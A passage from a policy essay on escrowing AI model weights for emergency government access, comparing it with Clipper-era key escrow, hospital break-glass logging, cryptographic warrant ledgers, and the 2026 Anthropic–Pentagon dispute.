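Once the model is running, the authority still needs time to examine it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. In practice, outside evaluators had one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. An authority that needs an answer in two days should ask a narrow question, such as whether a reported jailbreak works. A thorough examination would require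 renewing the clause's seven-day limit.

Rehearsals should cover the steps that depend on people:

- reaching the key holders at night without warning
- starting a model of the right size on the emergency machines, using the deposited software
- running the approved programs and confirming that the enclave rejects others
- shutting everything down and accounting for every copy

Most drills could use an open model such as Mistral Large 4 instead of the deposit, because it is large enough to test the machines and a leak would do no harm. The deposit itself would still need an occasional test, since a drill with an open model cannot show whether a file is missing from the deposit.

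### Lessons from source-code inspection centres

If enclaves cannot yet handle a large model, supervision can rely on buildings and people instead. Governments have used this approach to examine software they were not allowed to take away. In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, to check the security of its equipment in British networks. Huawei employed the staff, but the British government vetted them, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior official from Britain's signals intelligence agency supervised their work.

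The centre found many faults in the code, so inspection without possession can produce useful results. But it had trouble confirming that the source code it examined matched the software running in the networks. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. An auditor of an escrowed model has the same problem confirming that the deposited model is the one customers use. For ordinary software, a good solution is a "reproducible build", in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Google's pilot also fell short of this, because building one part of its operating system required private signing keys that outsiders did not have.

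An inspection room would work better for weights than for source code in one respect, because an engineer can memorise a clever piece of code but not two terabytes of weights. The room would need a connection to a data centre, though, and staff would have to search visitors for storage devices. Charnock and colleagues point out that review rooms, escorts and personnel checks are routine in other industries. However, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls on-site evaluation the preferred but currently unfeasible option.

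METR's visits to OpenAI show that a developer can host outsiders who examine confidential records, although those investigators could not run the main model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations still give no access to a developer's live internal systems. If the developer cooperates, investigators could work in a room on its premises, and the authority would not need to open the deposit. If the developer has collapsed, the custodian would have to provide the room, the machines and the escorts.

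### Closing the deposit again

When access ends, the operator must destroy every working copy, including the decrypted weights in memory and any temporary files, backups or crash reports that contain parts of them. The operator must also destroy retrained models and adapters, since a version without refusals may be more dangerous than the deposit. Investigators may need to keep their findings, but a working jailbreak or a dataset for removing safeguards needs its own protection because it would help an attacker.

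An enclave makes much of this easier because the chip destroys the memory key at shutdown. Anything left in memory then becomes unreadable, and so does anything on disk whose key was held only in that memory. Without an enclave, staff would have to find and erase each copy, and possibly destroy the drives.

Before the enclave shuts down, it should also encrypt the weights again with a new file key, and the custodians should replace their old encrypted copies with the new one. If the holders used threshold decryption, they can keep their key shares because they never revealed them. If they instead combined their shares to rebuild the whole key, the custodians must re-encrypt every deposit that used it under a new key.

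None of this can prove that no other copy exists. An attestation can show which program ran in an enclave, and an inspector can check that known drives are blank, but neither would reveal a drive an official had hidden. If such a copy leaks, the authority should tell the developer immediately so both can prepare for attackers who have the model. Changing the keys would protect the custodians' copies but would not stop the leaked weights from working.

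## What happened to key escrow in cryptography

The Clipper chip, a famous predecessor of weight escrow, failed. Security researchers have argued against similar key-storage schemes ever since, and anyone who proposes weight escrow will have to answer them.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device for encrypting calls on an ordinary telephone. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that US officials feared criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy a large number of the devices at more than $1,000 each. The government announced the chip in April 1993.

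Clipper also offered companies something they wanted. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so selling it abroad required an arms-export licence, but companies could export products with Clipper freely. In return, the government kept a copy of a secret "unit key" that was different for every chip. Agents would use it to decrypt a call in five steps:

1. At the start of the call, the two phones agree on a new key for that call only.
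2. The chip encrypts this call key with its unit key and sends the result down the line, along with its serial number.
3. Agents with a court order record the call and recover the serial number.
4. They give the number to two agencies, each of which returns its half of the unit key.
5. They combine the halves, use the unit key to recover the call key, and decrypt the call.

The two agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. According to an official statement reposted by Godwin (1994), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, someone who knew one half of a key was no closer to decrypting a call than someone who knew neither. This was a simpler version of the secret sharing described earlier, with two shares, both needed. Attorney General Janet Reno also issued procedures for releasing keys under federal,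 state and national security wiretap orders, according to a chronology by EPIC, a privacy group.

A unit key kept working after the wiretap order expired, so agents who had it could decrypt any call they had recorded from that chip, whether or not the order covered it. Commenters on the draft standard asked for a system that would enforce the expiry date. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that procedures for handling the keys were outside the scope of a technical standard.

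Nearly all the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed the Escrowed Encryption Standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of them, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. Some commenters objected that a government cannot be an independent escrow agent for itself, and this objection also applies to weight escrow. NIST approved the standard anyway, for voluntary use. It estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

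### Why the scheme was abandoned

AT&T's device was the only product that ever used the chip, according to Crypto Museum. In 1994, Blaze found that users could defeat the escrow feature. Criminals also had little reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. For written messages, they could use PGP, a free encryption program that had already spread around the world.

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin tried to find out which of the scheme's problems was decisive. They approached 55 people, including former officials, executives and campaigners, and interviewed about a dozen. They conclude that it was industry's warning that key escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. Foreign customers would prefer products whose keys were not held in Washington. The sample is small, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that interviewees may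 have been defending their own records. In 2003, Pednekar-Magal and Shields had given more weight to Congress, which they thought would have ended the scheme if the White House had not.

The government had dropped Clipper by 1998. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) say the wider campaign for key escrow ended in 2000, partly because of pressure from industry and resistance from the European Union. They believe their own 1997 technical findings also helped end it. Still, the scheme seems to have failed mainly because companies and customers did not want it, so its failure does not prove that it could not have been built securely.

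### The technical case against key escrow

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and eight colleagues, 1997) contains that proof, or the nearest thing to it. The paper examines what governments were asking for rather than attacking a particular design. Governments wanted access to nearly all encrypted data within two hours, at any time of day, and without the owner's knowledge.

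The system would have been enormously complex. The authors expected that by 2000 it could involve thousands of products, thousands of organisations holding keys, tens of thousands of police forces and hundreds of billions of keys for individual calls and messages. For each request, staff would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the key, send it securely and record what they had done. With a two-hour limit, they would have little time to investigate anything that looked wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they handled 1,000 requests a day and made a mistake in one out of 10,000. They would then release

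365,000 ÷ 10,000 = 36.5

keys a year to the wrong person or for the wrong reason.

A store of keys is also an attractive target. An intruder who breaks into an escrow agent may get the secrets of all its customers, rather than those of a single company. An employee could also sell the keys or give in to blackmail. Splitting each key reduces the danger, but the 1997 report says it at least doubles the agents' costs, and thieves could still try to steal the whole key once the police have put it together. By 2015, Abelson and colleagues thought the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline.

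Key escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, in which two computers agree on a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. A thief who breaks in on Friday cannot read Monday's messages, because the key no longer exists. Key escrow requires someone to keep a means of decrypting Monday's messages in case the police ask for them, and a thief might find it. The 2015 report states that every known method of escrow with a third party has this problem.

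The same report suggests that the greatest obstacle may be the number of governments involved. If the US can demand access, other countries will demand it too. A British company with users in China might have to give the Chinese police access. German companies might refuse to use a system that let the US government read their data, especially if they could buy a local one that didn't. It is hard to imagine a single escrow agent that both the US and China would trust.

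### The reply from governments

Officials have mostly defended lawful access on legal grounds. In 1994, NIST answered privacy concerns by pointing out that agents would need legal authority to decrypt anything. After the 2015 Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris, British Prime Minister David Cameron said that Britain should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. The British government still argues this way. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a spokesperson who compared decrypting data to searching a home, a parcel or a car, all of which a judge can authorise.

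The comparison with a search warrant explains why a government might want the power, but it does not answer the objection that key escrow makes every user less secure, since a warrant to search one house does not weaken the locks on the others.

As director of the FBI, James Comey wanted a "front door" governed by court orders. He argued that companies should design interception into their products from the start because adding it later would be riskier. This is sensible engineering advice, but the NSA designed Clipper with escrow from the start, and researchers still found flaws in it. Comey also gave no testable specification, which Abelson and colleagues asked for before any legislation.

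People also dispute whether the police need this access. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that by 1995 it would be able to understand at most 40% of its wiretaps, and perhaps none. That did not happen, and the 2015 report argues that the police gained far better sources of information in the meantime. But the forecast was about phone calls, so its failure does not settle whether the police need access to today's backups and messages, which even the provider may be unable to read.

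In 2018, technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, responded to the old objection that criminals would avoid any system with built-in access. According to Martin, they argued that the details of such a scheme would probably become public anyway and that criminals would not just switch services. They may be right about ordinary criminals, who often use whatever their friends use, but foreign spies are probably more careful.

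### What happened to wiretap systems that companies built

Phone companies have had built-in wiretap functions for decades, and outsiders have abused them. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, somebody listened to the calls of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. According to the 2015 report, "unknown parties" did this through the lawful-access function of a telephone switch belonging to Vodafone Greece.

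The report also cites Telecom Italia, where insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money. It adds that the NSA examined switches built to meet government wiretap rules and found security problems in every one submitted.

These cases are good evidence that a permanent means of access attracts abuse, but weaker evidence against a sealed deposit. The eavesdroppers in Greece misused a function in a machine that was always running and connected to a network. A deposit resembles that machine only while an authority has it open.

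People often cite a more recent example, Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign against American phone companies that was linked to China and became public in 2024. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports that US officials alleged the hackers targeted nine companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and stole "telephone audio intercepts" and many call records. The hackers got in through flaws in Fortinet and Cisco equipment, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*.

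Press reports in 2024 claimed that the hackers had also entered the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which is why critics of lawful access find the case useful. Neither of these later accounts confirms that claim. "Audio intercepts" might mean recordings made for the police, or calls the hackers recorded themselves. The known way in was through ordinary network equipment, even if the hackers also reached the wiretap systems. Salt Typhoon shows that a capable state can get into large American companies, but it is much less clear that lawful access made this easier.

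### The UK's orders to Apple

Britain's dispute with Apple is about making a company keep its own keys, so it resembles on-demand access more than escrow. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups and can decrypt the backups when it receives a lawful request. Customers who turn on the optional Advanced Data Protection feature keep the keys to most of their data on their own devices, and Apple can no longer read that data.

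In February 2025, news organisations reported that the UK government had ordered Apple to keep its ability to read customers' data. The order was a technical capability notice, which the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) describes as a secret order compelling a company to change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers. That month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in the UK.

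The original demand reportedly extended to users outside Britain. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the government withdrew it after objections from Washington, then issued a second notice that covered only British users. Apple challenged both notices. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025), which hears surveillance cases, published a judgment in the first case in April 2025. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, this was a summary, and only Apple and the government received the full reasoning. Apple filed its second complaint in July 2026.

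On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to confirm or deny for almost two years. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the judges saw little harm in official confirmation because they inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings behind earlier reports, and that they agreed to keep the notice's contents secret. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new British customers still could not turn the feature on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple does not seem to have set a deadline.

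Apple removed a security feature from a whole country and, as far as anyone knows, did not build a backdoor into it. A developer could respond similarly to a deposit order by withdrawing its model from the country that issued it, leaving the authority with no deposited weights to open. The case also shows that a government can keep an order to a company officially secret for a long time, even after newspapers have reported it.

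### How far the comparison holds

| | Key escrow | Weight escrow |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | Hundreds of billions of keys, on the 1997 estimate | Perhaps a few dozen models |
| How often someone asks | Many times a day | Less than once a year |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Up to 36 hours before gathering key shares, under the specimen clause |
| Who knows about an opening | Not the owner of the key | The developer, if it still exists |
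| What a thief can read or use | Messages the thief has also intercepted | The whole model |
| Repair after a theft | A new key protects future messages | None |

The argument from complexity is much weaker for model weights. With one request a year and the same error rate as before, a clerical mistake would open a deposit about once in 10,000 years. Deliberate misuse is a much greater worry. Rare use is also a disadvantage because people forget procedures they never practise. Handling the keys would be simple, but running a large, unfamiliar model on emergency machines would be difficult.

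The longer deadline lets weight escrow use precautions that were judged impractical for the police in the 2015 report. Holders can keep their shares offline in different places, and a judge has time to ask questions. But this depends on lawmakers accepting the delay. If an authority required access to any model within two hours, at any time of day, holders would have to keep their shares on connected machines and approve requests almost automatically, and the old objection to key escrow would apply in full.

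The 1997 report also accepted one use for key recovery. A business may want a spare key to stored data that it cannot recreate, and the report mentions dividing the key among several people as one way to provide this. Nobody needs a spare key to a phone call, because the callers can ring again. Model weights are stored data and very expensive to recreate, so in this respect weight escrow looks more like the recovery the critics thought reasonable. But the spare key to the weights would serve a public authority as well as, or instead of, the owner.

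Secrecy was a large part of the case against Clipper. Abelson and colleagues call the owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse, but owners can't watch for misuse of access they don't know about. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that all the parties to ordinary escrow can see the terms. Weight escrow could meet that standard because the developer signs the agreement and can object when an authority asks for access. However, a developer that has collapsed has nobody left to object, and a law could forbid one that is still operating to speak publicly, as British law generally does with capability notices. Newer cryptography might let outsiders see when the escrow is opened in some cases.

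Forward secrecy has no direct equivalent for model weights. It works by deleting keys that nobody needs any more, but a developer has to keep its weights for as long as it sells the model. Escrow interferes with deletion only when it preserves a model that the developer would otherwise have destroyed.

Clipper met commercial objections because customers feared that the US government would listen to their calls. Opening a deposit of model weights would not normally reveal what customers had typed, so foreign customers have less reason to avoid an escrowed model. But the developer has more reason to resist escrow, because the deposit contains its most valuable property.

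The problem of many governments carries over almost unchanged. If Washington required a deposit, London, Brussels and Beijing could each ask for one as a condition of selling there. In the earlier example, one extra copy with a 0.1% yearly risk was worthwhile if a theft cost less than five times what the copy would save. Suppose that ten governments each held a separate copy with the same risk, and that the risks were independent. The chance of losing at least one in a year would be

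1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

If the nine extra copies did not help in any more emergencies, escrow would be worthwhile only if a theft did less than half as much harm as escrow prevented. The extra copies might help a country that had lost access to the model, but that benefit would have to be large to make up the difference. A developer might also face demands that its own government's export controls forbid it to meet.

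Theft is a more serious risk for weight escrow than for key escrow. A thief with a Clipper unit key could decrypt only recorded calls from one phone. The owner could protect all later calls by buying another phone, but no new key or device would undo a theft of decrypted weights. A few dozen weight files are much easier to protect than billions of keys, but each failure could be far more serious.

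Stolen weights lose value as better models become freely available, whereas a recorded conversation may stay embarrassing for decades. Weight escrow could therefore borrow the idea behind forward secrecy, with the holders destroying their shares of a model's key once the model is no better than one anybody can download. Somebody who had stolen the encrypted file years earlier could then never get the key from them. The authority would also lose access to its copy of the old model, which would matter to an investigator studying a past incident but hardly at all to a hospital that needed a working model.

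## How misuse can be prevented and detected

A weight deposit would rarely be opened, so someone could examine every opening. That helps only if each opening leaves a record, someone reads it, and the reader can act on it. The record's usefulness also depends on who is misusing the deposit.

| Threat | Main safeguards | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the weights | Encryption, divided keys, offline storage, a limit on outgoing data | Attacks on the machines while the model is running |
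| A custodian's staff abuse their position | Keys held by other organisations, two people always present | Enough insiders working together |
| Officials use the model beyond the declared emergency | Approved programs in a secure enclave, automatic expiry, review | Improper work that looks like the approved purpose |
| A government takes the model for its own ends | Judges, the legislature, key holders in other countries | A new law, or force |

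Logs are better at deterring staff and officials, who can be named and can lose their careers, than at deterring outsiders. A foreign spy agency like the one suspected in the Salt Typhoon campaign would hardly care if a log revealed the theft a week later, so the scheme has to rely on keeping such attackers out. A government may also dislike publicity, but it can influence who investigates and whether anyone is prosecuted.

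### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have used break-glass access for decades. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, requires them to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records in an emergency. The rule does not prescribe a method, so a sealed envelope of passwords might satisfy it. Other provisions require them to log activity in their systems and review the logs regularly, but do not specify how many entries hospitals must review.

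Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that hospitals are lenient about access because care is unpredictable and getting the information in a crisis matters more than privacy. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), adds that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, whereas hospitals allow it. A weight escrow should refuse access when in doubt, because a leak would be permanent.

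The best-known evidence on how staff use these exceptions is *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006), which examined the access logs of a hospital record system in Norway. Staff had access according to their role, and could use an exception for anything their role did not cover. They used it so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Røstad and Edsberg did not think it could be called an exception. Nobody could audit the log for misuse, because it was too large and the stated reasons were too uninformative.

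*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures that probably come from this study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of the system's users had done so.

Røstad later analysed a month of logs from eight hospitals in central Norway. According to Hystad, staff used a general exception 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record openings, and a separate emergency override only 67 times. Hystad gives the overrides as 0.07% of openings, but the other figures imply a total of about 318,000 openings, which would make it 0.02%. The 17% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of one half, because it is a share of openings rather than patients. If staff open a patient's record ten times, once by exception, that counts as one patient out of one in the earlier measure but one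 opening out of ten in this one.

The emergency override may have stayed rare because it was more trouble to use. Such overrides commonly require a password and a reason, and under Norwegian guidance, hospitals should follow up every use as an incident. But staff could also use the general exception, which was easier, so the figures do not show that strict rules alone kept the override rare.

### What warnings achieve

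A warning can make people stop before they open a record. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto (*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, 2013). Portuguese law restricts these reports to certain specialists. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing.

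In the 44 months after the warning began, people outside the authorised group tried to open reports 5,608 times. They continued in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in the rest. They still opened more reports than before the warning, about 70 a month compared with 47, partly because the hospital now had almost three times as many reports.

The reasons users gave were of little use to an auditor. One person chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" all 131 times. Another typed almost the same sentence, about having requested the patient's test, 124 times. These users may well have had good reasons. Since 91% of all attempts came from outside the authorised group, the list of authorised staff was probably too short. Ferreira and colleagues recommend reviewing the list, and note that hospitals rarely use their auditing functions unless they are investigating a serious breach.

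A quick warning after the first offence seems to reduce repeat offences. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a seven-month trial with 444 employees of a large medical centre whom monitoring software had caught opening records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had noticed. Four of them (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email.

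The paper says that the centre chose the recipients at random but also calls the trial nonrandomised, so it is unclear how similar the two groups were. One of its authors works for Protenus, which sells monitoring software. Still, the difference is very large, and it makes sense that people stop snooping when they know someone is watching. For model weights, the weakness is that the email arrives after the first offence, and an official who copies the weights once does not need to do it again.

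### How an exception becomes routine and its log goes unread

In the Norwegian and Portuguese hospitals, the ordinary access rules did not cover ordinary work, so staff used the exception to do their jobs. Using it became a habit, and the few improper uses were hidden among thousands of proper ones. A 2008 study that Hystad cites found that a third of the most frequent users of the general exception at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, did not consciously choose a reason from the list. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating, and the rest said they got used to it.

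Overrides can also become routine with medicines. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, discusses "habitual overriding" of the pharmacist's check. It links frequent overrides to confusing rules, poor training and queues at the cabinet.

Once exceptions are common, nobody can read the whole log. Rikshospitalet's staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. Norwegian hospitals mostly relied on spot checks, or checked a record when a patient asked or was well known. Software can narrow the search. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012, a program scored 7.3 million lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and 29 of those went to managers for follow-up.

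Weight escrow would avoid most of this misuse if deposits were rarely opened. An authority that asked to open one every month would be using escrow as a routine source of models, and lawmakers should then create a separate route for routine access, such as scheduled testing. Authorities should also not be able to justify a request by picking a reason from a drop-down list.

The log of what happens during a session could still grow too long. If ten investigators each send the model 200 prompts a day for seven days, they produce

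10 × 200 × 7 = 14,000 prompts.

One reviewer would need 233 hours, or about 29 eight-hour days, to read about 14,000 prompts at one minute each. The agreement should therefore include funding for several reviewers. They could use software to pick out unusual prompts, then read those and a random sample of the rest. They should start on the first day, while they can still stop the session.

Logging can also discourage proper work. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers in which 5.1% had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. An investigator testing whether a model would help with a weapon might similarly hesitate to ask it. Approving such tests in writing beforehand would protect the investigator and make unapproved tests easier to spot.

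### Break-glass encryption

Hospital logs are reliable only if the hospital's software records each opening accurately. Some cryptographers have tried to make secret openings impossible, or at least detectable, even if the people running the system are dishonest.

Scafuro (2019), in *Break-glass Encryption*, describes a scheme for someone who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses the key. The scheme lets the company break the encryption exactly once. If the company does so without the owner's permission, the owner can detect this and prove it to others. If the owner requested the emergency access, the company learns nothing about the files. The scheme needs no trusted third party, but it relies on tamper-proof hardware. Scafuro presents it as a demonstration that such a scheme is possible rather than a finished product.

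In a weight escrow, the custodian would take the place of the cloud company and the developer would be the owner. A developer still operating could check whether the custodian had opened the deposit. If the developer had collapsed, somebody else would have to check, so the agreement should name a successor to do this.

### Warrants that work only after publication

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, apply a similar idea to police access to encrypted messages. Their system has a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and to which people can only add. Police would use it as follows:

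1. They choose which messages they want and ask a judge for a warrant.
2. The judge approves or rejects the request.
3. The police activate an approved warrant by publishing two things on the ledger. One is a proof that the warrant obeys a public policy, such as a limit on the number of targets. The other is some information about the warrant, whose level of detail the system's designers decide in advance.
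4. They can then decrypt the messages the warrant covers, and no others.

The mathematics enforces the third step. Kaptchuk writes in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the master key should be unusable if the warrant breaks the policy or no audit trail exists. The police could still abuse the system by obtaining an improper warrant, but they would leave public evidence. Green and colleagues therefore call the system abuse-resistant rather than impossible to abuse.

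This works fairly well for messages that people send after the police activate a warrant. The sender's phone reads the ledger and encrypts an extra copy that the police can open only if the warrant applies. Older messages are much harder, because the sender encrypted them before anyone knew there would be an investigation. Green and colleagues handle these with "witness encryption", which locks a message with a mathematical statement instead of an ordinary key. Anyone who can prove the statement, in this case that a valid warrant is on the ledger, can unlock the message. General versions of witness encryption are far too slow for practical use. Green and colleagues also prove that any system that offers the same guarantees for old messages must contain some form of it.

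An escrowed model poses the same difficulty as an old message because the developer encrypts it long before the emergency. But there would be only a few dozen deposits and very few requests, so people could check each request. Each key holder could refuse to help decrypt a model until they find the judge's order on the ledger.

Splitting a key among several holders gives a weaker guarantee than witness encryption. If three of five shares open a deposit, three dishonest holders can open it without publishing anything. Green and colleagues criticise designs that depend on auditors and key custodians because the custodians might collude or a thief might quietly copy their keys. Until witness encryption becomes practical, who holds the keys will matter more than which ledger is used.

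Some cryptographers think that governments will find some way to access encrypted data. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, argues that police already use undisclosed software flaws without accountability, and that an explicit mechanism with safeguards would do less harm. The argument has some force for model weights too, since a government with no lawful route in an emergency might pressure an employee or hack the developer. But no government is known to be secretly taking weights from developers, so a mechanism for accessing weights would not replace any known practice.

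### How a public log works

In a simple public log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If the operator later changes an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so do the fingerprints of all later entries. Anyone who saved the latest fingerprint before the change can see that the history has been altered.

The operator could still keep two versions of the log, one for the key holders that records the opening and one for everyone else that doesn't. To catch this, observers have to compare their latest fingerprints. A few universities, newspapers and foreign regulators could do so automatically every hour. Nobody can then rewrite the log without being detected, as long as at least some observers are honest and in contact.

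Some emergencies require secrecy, at least for a few days. The authority could at first publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the judge's order combined with a long random number. The number prevents outsiders from guessing the order's contents and checking their guess against the fingerprint. Everyone would know that someone had opened a deposit, but not which one or why. When the authority later published the order and the number, anyone could check that they matched the fingerprint. Without a deadline for publication, though, the public might never learn these details.

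These methods all work at the moment someone decrypts the deposit, and none of them controls a copy made afterwards. Decrypted weights can be run without further permission, so an official who took them home could run them on an offline computer for years without adding an entry to any log. Changing the keys, which is Green and colleagues' remedy for abuse, would not stop this. Only safeguards on the session itself, such as an enclave and a limit on outgoing data, can prevent someone from taking the weights out.

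### Who should keep the session log

Keeping a complete log conflicts with the European Commission's power, under Regulation 2026/1755, to make a developer turn off its logs so that test questions stay secret. A session can be fully logged and the questions kept secret if the developer does not keep the log. An enclave could record every prompt and program, encrypt the record for an independent reviewer, and publish only a hash of it. The developer would learn when the session started and ended and how much data left the enclave, but not the questions. The Commission would have little reason to object to a log the developer could not read, although it would have to accept that the reviewer could read it.

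### Notice, review, expiry and penalties

The developer should hear about a request before the deposit is opened, unless the developer has collapsed or a judge thinks one of its employees is involved in the emergency. It knows the model best and has the most to lose, so it will probably read any notice carefully. Norway applies the same principle to health records: under *Patient records* on the public portal Helsenorge, patients can see which hospital employees have opened theirs. A patient can spot a neighbour's name on the list, a connection that an auditor with a million entries would miss.

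The authority should not be able to appoint, pay or dismiss the reviewer. A court or the legislature's audit office could choose the reviewer instead. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a session while it is running.

Expiry works best when the machine enforces it. Clipper's unit keys had no enforced expiry, but an enclave could require a new signed approval from the key holders every 24 hours and shut down without one. A seven-day session would then need seven approvals, including the first. This would be more work for the holders, but if they discovered misuse, they could end the session by withholding the next approval.

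Reports to the legislature are useful against officials who exceed their authority, as long as the members who receive them can act. If only a few members may read a secret report and cannot discuss it, they may have little influence. An unclassified yearly count of requests, openings and refusals would at least show whether an emergency power was becoming routine.

Heavy penalties would deter some staff from selling a model, though a foreign state might offer enough to outweigh any fine. Penalties are even weaker against a government, because prosecutors are usually part of the executive branch. If the developer could sue the authority for the value of leaked weights, enforcement would not depend on a prosecutor, but the developer would have to prove that the leak came from the escrow. A hidden mark in each decrypted copy might provide that proof, unless the thief found and removed it.

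### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most of these safeguards depend on the government accepting a refusal. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows the pressure a refusal can bring.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans for either use, and argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It also said that the law did not protect people enough from surveillance, because the government can lawfully buy detailed records of their movements and browsing, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life.

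Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. But a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells, and the government could buy from another company, as it did almost immediately from OpenAI.

The government did more than change supplier. According to press reports, officials threatened in February either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its model without the restrictions or to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated its model as essential and the second treated it as a danger. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

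Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and later decisions may have changed them.

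If Anthropic's weights had been in escrow, the key holders would have had good grounds to refuse to release them, because there was no emergency and other models were available. But a formal right to refuse may do little to protect a holder that depends on the same government. Anthropic was rich and had many other customers, whereas a small vault company that earned most of its income from federal contracts might not survive the same label long enough to win in court.

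Courts may also rule too late to prevent misuse. Anthropic waited 27 days from Hegseth's announcement for its first court victory. A court can still lift a label after that long, but officials could have copied an opened deposit many times by then. If a holder refuses to open the deposit, it should therefore stay closed until a judge has ruled, and the law should meanwhile protect the holder from retaliation. A duty judge could hear the objection within hours, so that one stubborn holder can't delay the response to a real emergency.

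Key holders' right to refuse should also be narrow. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic would apply even more strongly to a key holder that blocked an opening because it disliked a military operation, since the holder did not make the model. Holders should be able to refuse if the judge's order is missing, has expired, names a different model, or allows officials to take a copy that the agreement forbids. The court and the legislature should decide whether the purpose is acceptable.

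Putting some of the holders abroad would protect against a government that ignored its own courts. Suppose there are four holders, two in the United States and two in allied countries, and any three can open the deposit. Washington could force the two American holders to cooperate but would still need one foreign holder. The two foreign holders could not open it by themselves either. With the earlier assumption that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable, an opening would fail

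1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

of the time, compared with 0.86% for three of five. The two foreign holders could also block an American emergency together, and the US government might forbid the arrangement under export controls.

If every holder were American, they could probably refuse an informal request, and perhaps an unlawful order if a judge acted quickly. They could not hold out for long against a new statute or a court that sided with the government. A secret order would be even harder to resist, because the holders might not be able to ask the public for support.

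A government willing to threaten key holders could also seize the developer's own servers, where the weights are already in use and can be taken without any key holders. Developers face that risk with or without escrow. But seizing a large company's data centre would be hard to hide, whereas three threatened key holders could open a deposit in an afternoon without the developer knowing.
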